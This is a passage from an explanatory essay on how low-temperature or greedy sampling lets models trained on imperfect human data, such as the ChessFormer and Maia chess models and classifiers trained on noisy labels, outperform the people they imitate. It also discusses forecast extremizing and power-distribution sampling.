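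The proposition also relies on unlimited data. Just as Condorcet's theorem requires many voters when each is only slightly better than chance, a model needs many observations when the correct move has only a narrow lead. With ten specialists, the correct move leads each rival move by 0.1, and a few hundred observations of the same position would reveal this reliably. With 1,000 specialists, the lead shrinks to 0.001, and revealing it would take about a million observations. A real model can pool what it learns from similar positions, but the theory does not cover how much this helps.

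### Extremizing in forecasting

Forecasters had been using the same kind of transformation for years before anyone applied it to imitation learning. When many people estimate the probability of an event, the average of their estimates tends to be too cautious, and moving it closer to 0 or 1 often improves it. This adjustment is known as extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

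*t*(*p*) = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

This is the temperature rule for two options, with τ = 1/*a*. With *a* = 2.5, it turns an average forecast of 0.7 into 0.89. A forecast of 0.5 stays the same, and no forecast crosses 0.5, just as temperature never changes which option is more likely.

One of the two reasons Baron and colleagues give for the excessive caution is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the best possible estimate is 0.99, a forecaster can be too high by at most 0.01 but too low by as much as 0.99, so random errors pull the average towards 0.5. Taking the median instead avoids this problem.

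The other reason is that forecasters know they are missing information, and sensibly moderate their estimates. If everyone gives a probability of 0.6 but based on different evidence, somebody who had all the evidence could be much more confident. This moderation affects the median too. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. If they all rely on the same news report, their agreement adds little, and there is less reason to move the average.

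Baron and colleagues used data from a forecasting study in which 1,973 people estimated the probabilities of international events, such as election results. They looked for the exponent that would have given the best Brier score on 80 questions with two possible outcomes. The Brier score measures accuracy using squared error, so lower is better.

| Forecasters, by their own rating | Best exponent for the mean | Equivalent temperature | Brier score before | Brier score after |
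|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | 2.43 | 0.41 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Less expert | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.196 | 0.139 |

The less expert group needed the stronger correction and ended with the better score. However, the researchers already knew the outcomes when they chose each exponent, and they present the figures as a demonstration. The medians needed smaller exponents, 1.78 for the experts and 2.34 for the others, which fits the idea that random errors affect the median less.

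The best exponent varies from crowd to crowd. Baron and colleagues later found cases where it was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. Results also vary for language-model forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that extremizing significantly improved accuracy, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a test in which a fixed exponent of √3 (about 1.73) slightly worsened the average forecast of a group of models, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

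A forecaster must avoid overcorrecting, because a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores badly. But a chess model only has to choose a move. If the mode is the best move in a position, the model loses nothing by playing it with probability 1, so the temperature can go to zero.

### When the game reveals who is playing

The equal weights in the mixture are less realistic for a chess game than for a list of separate questions, because the model's input is the whole game so far, which contains clues about the players. A player who has already blundered twice is more likely to be weak, and a well-trained model's prediction of the next move will reflect this.

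Suppose that half of the demonstrators are strong and blunder on 10 per cent of their moves, and the other half are weak and blunder on 40 per cent. After one blunder, the probability that the player is weak is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and after two it is 0.94. If the player instead makes ten moves without a blunder, the probability that the player is strong is 0.98. The model's distribution is still an average over demonstrators, but it gives increasing weight to those who play like this player. A low temperature then gives the most popular move among those demonstrators, which may differ from the most popular move among all of them.

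There is some evidence that chess models estimate players' skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a model that had learned only to predict moves. The classifiers were trained to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. He chose widely separated groups because players with closer ratings, such as 1700 and 1900, are hard to tell apart. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model estimates skill while it works out the possible moves, and that the estimate then influences which move it selects. Finding skill information in the activations does not prove that the model uses it this way.

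Zhang and colleagues gave their models no ratings, but other models receive them directly. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess model called Allie, whose input begins with both players' ratings so that a user can ask for play at a chosen level.

Identifying the player does not by itself overturn Proposition 1. If the only clues are the player's earlier moves, sampling every move at temperature 1 produces the same games, with the same probabilities, as picking one demonstrator before the first move and copying that person until the end. Against the same opponents, the model's average result is still the demonstrators' average.

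When a low temperature helps the model avoid rare blunders, its games look like those of a stronger player, which should shift the weights towards stronger demonstrators and improve its later moves. But if the model reaches a position through a mistake that many players share, the weights should shift towards people who make such mistakes.

### Sharpening each token or the whole text

Propositions 1 to 4 treat every decision as a single choice from a list. Language models build their answers from many tokens and apply the temperature to each token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that applying the temperature token by token is not the same as sharpening the distribution over complete answers.

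The difference can matter even for one chess move. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained write their moves one character at a time, so the temperature presumably acts on characters. In standard notation, a queen move starts with Q and a knight move with N. Suppose that a model gives one queen move a probability of 0.40 and each of three knight moves a probability of 0.20:

- Q (0.40), followed by the only queen move (1.00): total 0.40
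- N (0.60), followed by one of three knight moves (0.33 each): total 0.20 each

The queen move is the most probable move, but N is the most probable first character, so a greedy model writes N and plays a knight move. This is like having the audience vote first on which piece to move and then on where to move it.

At temperature 0.5, the model squares the probabilities of the first character, 0.40 for the queen and 0.60 for the knight, and rescales them to 0.31 and 0.69. The three knight moves are equally likely, so the second step still splits the 0.69 equally among them. Squaring the probabilities of the complete moves instead would raise the queen move's probability to 0.57.

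| What is sharpened | Queen move | Each knight move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Each character, temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| The whole move, exponent 2 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Each character, temperature 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The whole move, exponent 4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

Lowering the temperature in the usual way, one token at a time, can make the most popular move rarer. Token-by-token sharpening adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a token, then raises the sum to a power. Sharpening whole texts raises each text's probability to that power before adding, which favours tokens that lead to a few very probable texts. Karan and Du call the distribution produced by sharpening whole texts the power distribution.

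Token-by-token sharpening is sometimes better. If the three knight moves are equally good and the queen move is a blunder, counting the knight moves together keeps them from splitting the vote. A vote over final answers also groups different texts, but by their conclusions rather than their first tokens.

Computing the power distribution exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their method starts with a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. Repeating this many times makes the model generate almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

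Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the small open models tested, solved 49.6 per cent of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 with plain sampling, 69.0 per cent at temperature 0.25 and 74.8 per cent with the new method. Ordinary low-temperature sampling achieved most of the improvement, although in theory it sharpens the wrong distribution. A low temperature can remove a small model's own random errors as well as errors it learned from people, and these scores don't separate the two.

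Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the extra gain comes from the power distribution. They argue that, with any realistic amount of computation, methods like Karan and Du's produce samples whose distribution is still far from it, and in effect just search for very probable texts. They compared a method related to Karan and Du's with a much simpler procedure, which draws several low-temperature samples and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The two did about equally well. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the related method solved 76.9 per cent of MATH500 and the simpler procedure solved 77.0 per cent.

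To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to reproduce it much more closely. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.4 per cent at a low temperature and 78.4 per cent after this training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 35.1 to 41.0 per cent. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a weaker model, improved only from 41.7 to 43.6 per cent on MATH500, while the less faithful method reached 46.6 per cent. A closer match to the power distribution therefore does not reliably give better answers.

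### When the most probable text is a bad text

Even perfect sharpening of whole texts can fail, because the most probable text may be unlike anything a person would write. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But that sequence is still extremely unlikely, and a typical one has about 60 heads. A text that uses the most popular word at every point can be just as untypical, even though each word is an ordinary choice.

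Denoising removes whatever is unusual, whether or not it is a mistake. This helps with arithmetic problems, where most unusual final answers are wrong, but it can hurt a story, whose unusual choices may make it worth reading. In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues drew attention to this problem in language models, whose most probable long texts could be dull or degenerate, for example repeating a phrase over and over.

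Strongly sharpening the distribution over whole texts also favours short answers, including ones that stop before solving the problem, because each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a text of ten tokens has a probability of about 0.35, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003.

Talwar and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no training in following instructions, to match the power distribution. Its answers became so short that the researchers could not report a score. Instruction-tuned models did better, which the researchers attribute to what such models have already learned about how long an answer should be.

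Karan and Du had found no such shortening. With their method, answers on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 from the unmodified model. Talwar and colleagues argue that results like this occur because approximate methods never get close to the power distribution, and so avoid the problem.

Ordinary low-temperature sampling can also worsen responses to open-ended requests. Karan and Du tested three models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges responses to 805 general prompts. Sampling at temperature 0.25 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29, although it raised the model's MATH500 result from 49.8 to 62.8 per cent. The other two models improved on both benchmarks.

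## Chess models trained on games by weak players

The proofs assume unlimited data and a model that matches the mixture exactly. Researchers can use chess to see what happens without those assumptions. Websites hold records of hundreds of millions of games, many by weak players, and a model trained on them can play opponents of known strength.

### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduces Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict the moves of ordinary chess players. Each network was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The bands run from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999.

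Each network receives the current position and the last six moves by each side, and plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability for a player in its band, a method called greedy decoding. Most strong chess programs also search, examining possible moves and replies several steps ahead. The Maia team left search out because it made the networks 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves. Without search, each network matched slightly more than half of the moves of the players it predicted best. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, matched only 33 to 41 per cent of human moves.

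The team wanted its networks to copy people rather than beat them. But it warns in its notes for programmers, CSSLab's *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, that the networks are stronger than their training ratings, because each makes "the average move of a player at that rating". Moves can't be averaged, so this presumably means the most common move, which is also what Ben plays in the auditorium. Zhang and Malach write that Maia was the main inspiration for their work. They had noticed that Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, consistently achieved a rating of about 1500.

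This observation alone proves little about voting. The Maia bots on Lichess use opening books (lists of prepared first moves) because the networks would otherwise play the same moves in every game, and these books may add some strength. Maia 1 also has no matching result at temperature 1, so we can't tell how much of its rating comes from always choosing the most probable move.

Most of the Maia networks were best at predicting players slightly stronger than those they had learned from. The 1100 network did best on players rated in the 1200s, and the 1500 network on players in the 1700s. This could be because a network leaves out the rarer mistakes of the players it learned from, so its moves resemble those of a somewhat better player. But good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, which could also explain the pattern.

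#### Mistakes that Maia can predict

Weak players' blunders are partly predictable. When a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact move about 25 per cent of the time. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) points out that nobody could predict which blunder a player would make if weak players simply mixed good moves with random blunders, as the single demonstrator in Proposition 3 does.

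Maia always selects its most probable move, so in the 25 per cent of cases where it correctly predicts a player's blunder, it would have made the same blunder. Greedy decoding therefore preserves a substantial share of these mistakes. In the other 75 per cent, Maia would have played a different move, though not necessarily a good one.

In one of the team's examples, White can attack the black queen by pushing a pawn to b6. The move is tempting but loses most of White's advantage. The four networks for players rated 1100 to 1499 predict the push, while the networks for stronger players predict the correct move, a capture on a6. If the networks predict their players accurately, an auditorium of 1400-rated players would tell Ben to push the pawn.

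### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of temperature directly in an experiment they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They trained several transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on Lichess games and named the models ChessFormers. Each has 50 million parameters, far fewer than most language models have.

The games came from the Lichess archive for January to October 2023, which holds about a billion games. The three models, ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, are each named after the highest rating that either player could have in the model's training games.

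The models learned from games written as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", by predicting one character at a time. The text contained no ratings and no judgements about which moves were good. Each game's result came at the end, so it could not help a model predict the moves.

A ChessFormer also receives no picture of the board and no rules. It has to work out where the pieces are from the list of moves, like a person playing blindfold, and it can write illegal moves. Training ran for 100,000 steps of about 125,000 characters each (about 12.5 billion in total) and took 6 to 12 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

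To check that a ChessFormer can generalize from one position to similar ones, Zhang and colleagues drew a map of the model's internal activations, with similar activations close together. Positions where one side had already won appeared in different areas from openings, and nearly identical openings appeared side by side. This suggests that the model represents who is winning, although nobody gave it that information. The map doesn't show whether the model's probabilities match the moves a real crowd would choose in a new position.

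### How the models got their ratings

A ChessFormer has no Lichess rating, so Zhang and colleagues estimated one from games against Stockfish. To measure Stockfish's strength on the Lichess scale, they set it to levels 1, 3 and 5, allowed it a tenth of a second per move, and had it play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level.

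The table gives the ratings they found for Stockfish and the points that the Elo formula predicts for two players against each level.

| Opponent | Rating on Lichess | Points from 100 games for a player rated 1000 | Points from 100 games for a player rated 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 1 | 1552 ± 45 | 4 | 43 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 1842 ± 45 | 1 | 12 |
| Stockfish level 5 | 2142 ± 59 | 0.1 | 2 |

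Over the full 300 games, a player rated 1000 would score about 5 points on average and a player rated 1500 about 57, a difference too large to plausibly be luck. For a model rated 1500, chance would typically shift the rating estimate by no more than about 55 points in either direction, and the uncertainty in Stockfish's own ratings adds to this.

A systematic error is harder to rule out, because the rating scale is carried over from people to Maia bots, then to Stockfish, and then to ChessFormer. Stockfish at a low level does not play like a weak person, so a model could do better or worse against it than against people with the same rating. But even a 200-point error would not bring a model rated 1500 down to 1000.

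A ChessFormer that wrote an illegal move could try again, but it lost the game after five failed attempts. This rule helps more at high temperatures. At a temperature near zero, the five attempts are almost always identical, so an illegal first attempt usually loses the game. At temperature 1 the attempts vary, and a model that writes an illegal move 20 per cent of the time would fail five times in a row only about once in 3,000 moves. The rule therefore can't explain why low temperatures did better. At temperatures above 1, some of the losses may come from illegal moves rather than bad ones.

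### Ratings at different temperatures

Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.001, at which the model almost always plays its most likely move, to 1.5, which makes unlikely moves more common. ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 exceeded the rating caps on their training games only at low temperatures. At 0.001 both were rated around 1500, although elsewhere in the paper the figure for ChessFormer 1000 is about 1450.

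| Model | Approximate rating at temperature 0.001 | Points above its cap |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | 1450 to 1500 | 450 to 500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | 1500 | 200 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | similar to the players in its data | none |

With a lead of 450 rating points, ChessFormer 1000 should score about 93 points from 100 games against the best players in its training data. ChessFormer 1300 should score about 76 against the best players in its own training data.

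The comparison between temperatures is the strongest part of the experiment, because the same trained model plays the same opponents at every temperature. The improvement must therefore come from how it chooses among moves.

Part of the improvement may come from suppressing the model's own random errors. But that alone would at best produce a perfect copy of the mixture, which by Proposition 1 performs no better than the average player in the data. To exceed the cap, the model must also avoid mistakes that the players made.

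ChessFormer 1500 is the exception. Its result is so close to its cap that the margin of error could hide a small gain or loss. But it clearly gained far less than 450 points, and a good account of the mechanism should explain why.

### Where the gain comes from

A lower temperature might improve every move slightly or a few moves a great deal. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues defined a quantity they call "favor". In a position *s*, it is

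the average of *r*(*s*, *a*) at a low temperature, minus the average of *r*(*s*, *a*) at temperature 1.

The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is Stockfish's estimate of the probability of winning after move *a*. A favor of 0.05 in a position means that choosing the move at low temperature raises this probability by 5 percentage points on average.

ChessFormer 1000 played 100 games at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1, averaging 38.2 moves per game, which gave about 3,820 positions to analyse. For each position, the analysis compared the move the model had played with 100 moves sampled from the same model at temperature 1. The analysis was repeated for temperature 0.75, and the chosen moves were also checked to see how often they were among the moves Stockfish rated highest.

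| Temperature | Average probability of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

At temperature 0.001 the average favor was 2.15 percentage points, but the improvement was small in most positions and more than 5 points in some. This is what we'd expect if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model plays a reasonable move 95 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a blunder that loses 40 points. Avoiding the blunders would gain 2 points per move on average. A 38-move game would contain about two blunders, enough to lose many games.

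Denoising raised ChessFormer 1000 to the level of a fairly ordinary Lichess player. Even at the lowest temperature, its move differed from Stockfish's first choice about 70 per cent of the time, though some of those moves would have been nearly as good. Its average probability of winning stayed below 50 per cent, which fits a rating about 100 points below its opponent's.

The gains per move do not add up to the gain per game. Zhang and colleagues based favor on the performance difference lemma, which allows such a sum if the value of each position is the result the temperature-1 model would get by playing on from there. Stockfish's estimates reflect much better play than that. Multiplying 2.15 points by 38.2 moves gives 82 points per game, an impossible gain in expected score, because a player rated 1450 scores only about 36 per cent in total against Stockfish level 1. A later blunder can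 undo the gain from an earlier good move, so favor is better for locating the improvement than for measuring its overall size.

#### A rook and two pawns

One position in the paper shows how a low temperature can remove candidate moves. Black has pawns on f2 and h2, each one step from becoming a queen, and wants to move a rook out of the way. At a higher temperature, the model gives substantial probability to two squares, f1 and g1.

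If Black's rook moves to f1, White's rook captures it. White's rook then blocks the pawn on f2 and guards h1, where the pawn on h2 would promote. Black has lost a rook and can't safely advance either pawn.

If the rook goes to g1, it is safe and the pawn on h2 can promote. White can move a bishop to g2 to guard both promotion squares, but Black can then capture White's rook on a1. As the temperature falls, the model settles on g1.

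The two moves look similar and have the same purpose, so a player who overlooks a single capture could easily choose f1. If most players see the capture, only a minority make the mistake, and a low temperature removes it. Zhang and colleagues chose their examples from positions where temperature made an unusually large difference, so the examples do not show how common the effect is.

### Did the 1500 model lack diversity?

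Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training data were not diverse enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. If so, players rated 1500 would make fewer random mistakes for a majority vote to remove.

To measure diversity, they looked at how widely players' choices spread in the same position. If *p*(*a*) is the share of players who chose move *a*, and *N* is the number of legal moves, their measure is the normalized entropy

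−Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*) / log₂ *N*.

Normalized entropy is 0 if all players choose the same move and 1 if they spread evenly over all legal moves. In Ben's position, the moves played had shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is 1.85 bits, and the maximum for 32 legal moves is 5 bits, so the normalized entropy is 0.37. If the players had split evenly between only two moves, it would be 0.2.

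Zhang and colleagues drew a million games from each data set and kept the positions for which they had more than 100 recorded moves. That left 2,681 positions for the 1000 cap, 3,037 for the 1300 cap and 3,169 for the 1500 cap. The average entropy was highest for the 1000 cap and lowest for the 1500 cap, as their explanation predicts.

This is weak support, partly because the researchers could measure diversity only in openings, early middlegames and some endgames. Most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data. Better players know more opening theory, which alone might make their opening moves agree more. The serious blunders may well come later, in positions that the measure leaves out.

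Entropy also doesn't measure whether the popular move is good. Suppose 60 per cent of players find the right move in one position and 40 per cent make the same blunder, while in another position the shares are reversed. The two positions have the same entropy if they have equally many legal moves. A greedy model always plays the right move in the first position and the blunder in the second. High entropy can also mean a position has many good moves, in which case there may be nothing to correct.

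With only three models, anything else that changes steadily with the cap would fit the pattern as well as entropy does, including the players' average skill and the number of games available. The data sets also overlap, because a cap is only an upper limit. The games available to ChessFormer 1500 include all those available to ChessFormer 1000, plus many by better players. If diversity simply means a wider range of people, ChessFormer 1500 had the most diverse data of the three.

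A more direct test would compare the most popular human move with Stockfish's choice in the same common positions. If the most popular move were much better than the average move among players rated below 1000, and the advantage were smaller among players rated below 1500, that would support the idea that the stronger group makes fewer mistakes that a vote can correct. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison. They also report the favor analysis only for ChessFormer 1000. Running it on ChessFormer 1500 would show whether lowering the temperature helped that model less.

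### Players in a hurry

Time pressure on the human players may also contribute to the gain. In blitz, a common format on Lichess, each player has 3 to 8 minutes for the whole game, and in bullet only one minute. Someone with ten seconds left may blunder in a position they would normally handle well, whereas ChessFormer has no time limit.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried to keep hurried moves out of Maia's training data. They excluded bullet and faster games, because players in them often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves, and discarded moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Zhang and colleagues describe no filter apart from the rating cap, so their training games probably include many hurried moves.

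Mistakes made in a hurry are likely to be idiosyncratic, because players run out of time at different moments, so removing them is still a form of denoising. However, ChessFormer 1000 may play like a 1000-rated player who has plenty of time to think. That would make the result less impressive, because the model would play better than its demonstrators did at blitz speed, but not necessarily better than they could with more time.

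ChessFormer also has the advantage of never losing on time. A person's rating includes games lost because the clock ran out, so a model that copied the person's moves exactly could earn a higher rating than the person. But ChessFormer has this advantage at every temperature, so it can't explain the difference in rating between temperature 1 and temperature 0.001.

Hurry seems to be only part of the explanation, because Maia 1 also rated well above its training band even though its team had filtered out the most hurried moves. The filter is incomplete, since a blitz player with a minute left is still in a hurry. Training a ChessFormer only on slow games, with the same rating caps, would give a clearer answer. The caps would have to account for Lichess giving each player a separate rating for each format.

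### Copying the better players

A model could also improve by imitating the stronger players in its data more than the weaker ones. Karvonen's chess model, which estimates the players' skill, provides evidence for this. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, he found a pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to skill. Adding this pattern while the model was playing raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

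The experiment suggests that the model uses its estimate of skill when it chooses moves, and that it can play better than it normally does without any change in temperature. A low temperature may have a similar effect in ChessFormer if it makes the model's games look like those of better players. This could help explain how ChessFormer 1000 approaches a rating of 1000, but not how it gets 450 points further, because a perfect copy of the best player in the data would only reach 1000.

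### A limit on what these models can learn

The rating caps for the three ChessFormers differed by up to 500 points, yet all three models finished near 1500. This suggests a different reason for ChessFormer 1500's failure. A small model that learns from human games without seeing the board may be unable to exceed a rating of about 1500. If so, ChessFormer 1000 had 500 points to gain and ChessFormer 1500 had almost none, however diverse its data were.

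The limit can't be a general property of small models that read games as text. Zhang and colleagues adapted their training code from Karvonen's, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) lists his largest model trained on Lichess games as having 50 million parameters, like the ChessFormers. Karvonen also trained a model on games by a strong chess engine. Other researchers tested a model of his in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) and estimated its rating with the white pieces at 2000, far above 1500, from the text of the moves alone. It lost every game with the black pieces, because the engine had always played White in its training games, and its overall rating was only 1301.

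That does not settle whether human games impose a lower limit. Maia can help answer this because its networks do receive the board. In May 2024, the chess blogger jk_182 tested them on 20,552 Lichess puzzles in *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*. Users had attempted each puzzle at least 20,000 times. The networks played without search, as their makers intended. The blogger then estimated ratings for three of the nine networks from the puzzles they solved.

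| | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle rating, counting a correct first move | 1411 | 1434 | 1435 |
| Puzzle rating, requiring the full solution | 1336 | 1362 | 1363 |

The three networks learned from players rated up to 800 points apart, but the networks' puzzle ratings differ by less than 30 points. On most positions the blogger tried, the networks chose the same move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had similarly found that the 1100 and 1900 networks agreed on 65 per cent of positions from human games. The blogger also found that the Lichess ratings of the 1100 and 1900 bots were less than 200 points apart.

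Puzzle ratings belong to a different pool from game ratings, so we can't conclude that Maia 1100 beats its demonstrators by 300 points or that Maia 1900 falls short by 500. Puzzles also test tactics, where calculating ahead matters most. The important result is that models trained on weak players' games end up close to models trained on much stronger players' games, even when they receive the board position as input. The ChessFormer results were similar.

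Models that imitate very strong players tend to be weaker than those players. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that learned only from moves and was rated between about 1870 and 1909 in games against Stockfish. Its developers trained 14 further versions, each on the games of one leading player, including Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura. Thirteen of the 14 versions became better at predicting their player's moves, but every version's rating stayed within 40 points of the original model's, hundreds of points below the player it imitated.

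The results for Allie, the model that receives both players' ratings, are similar. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* tested whether it could match the strength of human opponents at many skill levels. Without search, it did progressively worse against stronger opponents and could not keep up with those rated 2000 or more. Always choosing the most probable move did not solve the problem. A version that used search to choose moves matched people much better, with an average error of 49 rating points.

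A plausible reason is that strong players find many of their moves by calculating, and a network without search has to approximate that calculation in a single step. When the approximation is poor, the model's most probable move may not be the move that a majority of strong players would choose. In that case, lowering the temperature makes the model play its own most probable move more often, instead of the majority's move.

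Strong play does not require search, however. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chose its moves without search and reached a rating of 2374. The network, also called Chessformer, is a different system from ChessFormer. The version with that rating had 191 million parameters and learned from a powerful engine's games against itself. For each position, its training data contained a whole distribution over moves, based on the engine's search, whereas a record of a human game contains only the move the player chose.

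The limit near 1500 therefore probably depends on several things, including the size of the network and how much information the training games contain about each position. Zhang and colleagues' explanation could also be partly right. The two explanations predict different results for a model with 50 million parameters and a cap of 1800 or 2000. If about 1500 is the most such a model can reach from human games, it should stay near 1500, well below its cap. If the only problem is a lack of scattered mistakes to remove, it should play about as well as its demonstrators.

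Newer versions of Maia would allow a better test, because they predict human moves more accurately and a single model covers all skill levels. *Maia-2* (2024) combined the separate networks into one that takes the players' skill into account. Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 with their Chessformer design, and it also receives both players' ratings. It predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves on a test set where Maia-2 predicts 52.0 per cent and the original Maia 51.6 per cent.

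The researchers judge both systems mainly by how well they predict moves, and a better score does not mean stronger play. But a more accurate model should be closer to the real mixture, so its most probable move should more often be the one a crowd would choose. Testing Maia-3 with greedy play at rating settings of 1000, 1300, and so on would show how the gain changes with the strength of the people it imitates. Unlike the ChessFormer comparison, this test would use the same network and training data at every level.

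## Experiments with simulated experts

The chess results leave several explanations open because nobody controlled the players' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues could cap the ratings, but they couldn't make mistakes coincide in one group and not in another equally strong group. With simulated demonstrators, the experimenter knows the right answer to every question and decides who makes mistakes, how often, and whether the mistakes coincide. But simulated mistakes follow whatever rule the experimenter chose, so a simulation can show what a trained network does with independent mistakes, not how often people's mistakes are independent.

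### Networks that outperform their labels

Research on learning from noisy labels produced experiments with simulated experts years before the work on chess. In image classification, a network learns from labeled pictures, where the label might be the digit that someone has written. A person who supplies labels is a demonstrator whose only action is to name a class. The trained network normally answers with its most probable class, which is greedy decoding for a single choice.

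Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on correctly labelled images diluted with randomly labelled ones, then tested the networks on correctly labelled images.

| Images | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | 85% |
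| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5 | 70%, counting an answer as right if it is among the network's top five |

A random label for a digit is right one time in ten. With 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 labels in 101 are right, and each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10. The right digit leads each wrong one by one label in 101, and that lead was enough for a network trained on these labels to be right 91 per cent of the time. A network that sampled its answers in those proportions would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

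Such a narrow lead takes a lot of data to detect. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. We'd expect this increase from counting votes. If the lead shrinks to a fifth of its size, detecting it takes about 25 times as many labels in total. The share of labels that are certain to be correct also falls to about a fifth of what it was, so the number of correct labels has to rise about fivefold. Rolnick and colleagues found that the number needed grew slightly faster than this.

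They also tried concentrating the wrong labels on particular digits, using 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. It made little difference whether that label was a digit that networks easily confuse with the right one.

In most of these tests, the same image appeared many times with different labels, so the network could in principle have learned the most common label for each image. The results were essentially the same when the researchers used different images for the random labels. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) ruled out this explanation more directly in *Who Said What* by giving each digit only one label and corrupting some of the labels before training.

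| Share of training labels that were wrong | Network's error rate on new images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

Each image had only one label, so the network could not take a majority vote on any single image and must have combined the labels of similar images. A chess model has to do the same with positions that occur only once in its data. Guan and colleagues estimated that 60,000 labels, of which 80 per cent are wrong, carry as much information as about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

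They concluded that a network can be more accurate than its teacher, "provided the teacher's errors are random". Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved a version of this in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, for mistakes spread evenly over all the wrong classes. With *K* classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, the point at which each wrong label is as common as the right one. This limit is 90 per cent for ten classes and, as in Condorcet's theorem, 50 per cent for two. Priebe and colleagues have no such proof for uneven mistakes, but they conjecture that, in general, methods that use the noisy labels and correct for the noise will do better than methods that ignore those labels.

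### Five labellers with different faults

The wrong labels in these experiments come from a random draw for each image, like the guesses of the single demonstrator in Proposition 3. Zhang and colleagues built a small simulation in which the labellers are consistent and differ from each other. The task is to assign a list of 100 random numbers to one of ten classes. The true rule has 100 weights for each class, one for each number in the list. It scores a class by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products, then picks the class with the highest score.

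Each of five simulated labellers uses the true weights plus random errors, drawn once from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A labeller always gives the same answer to the same input, so asking it again would never reveal a mistake. Zhang and colleagues assigned each of 10,000 examples to a randomly chosen labeller, then trained a model of the same linear form on the labels.

The model beat the best of the five labellers when σ was large and the temperature was low. When σ is close to zero, the labellers make few mistakes, so there is little to correct. Larger errors partly cancel when averaged, because they point in different directions. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of σ/√5, or about 0.45σ, so a classifier that used the labellers' average weights would usually be closer to the truth than any of them. The model isn't trained on the weights,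 but fitting one linear rule to all five labellers' labels presumably has a similar effect.

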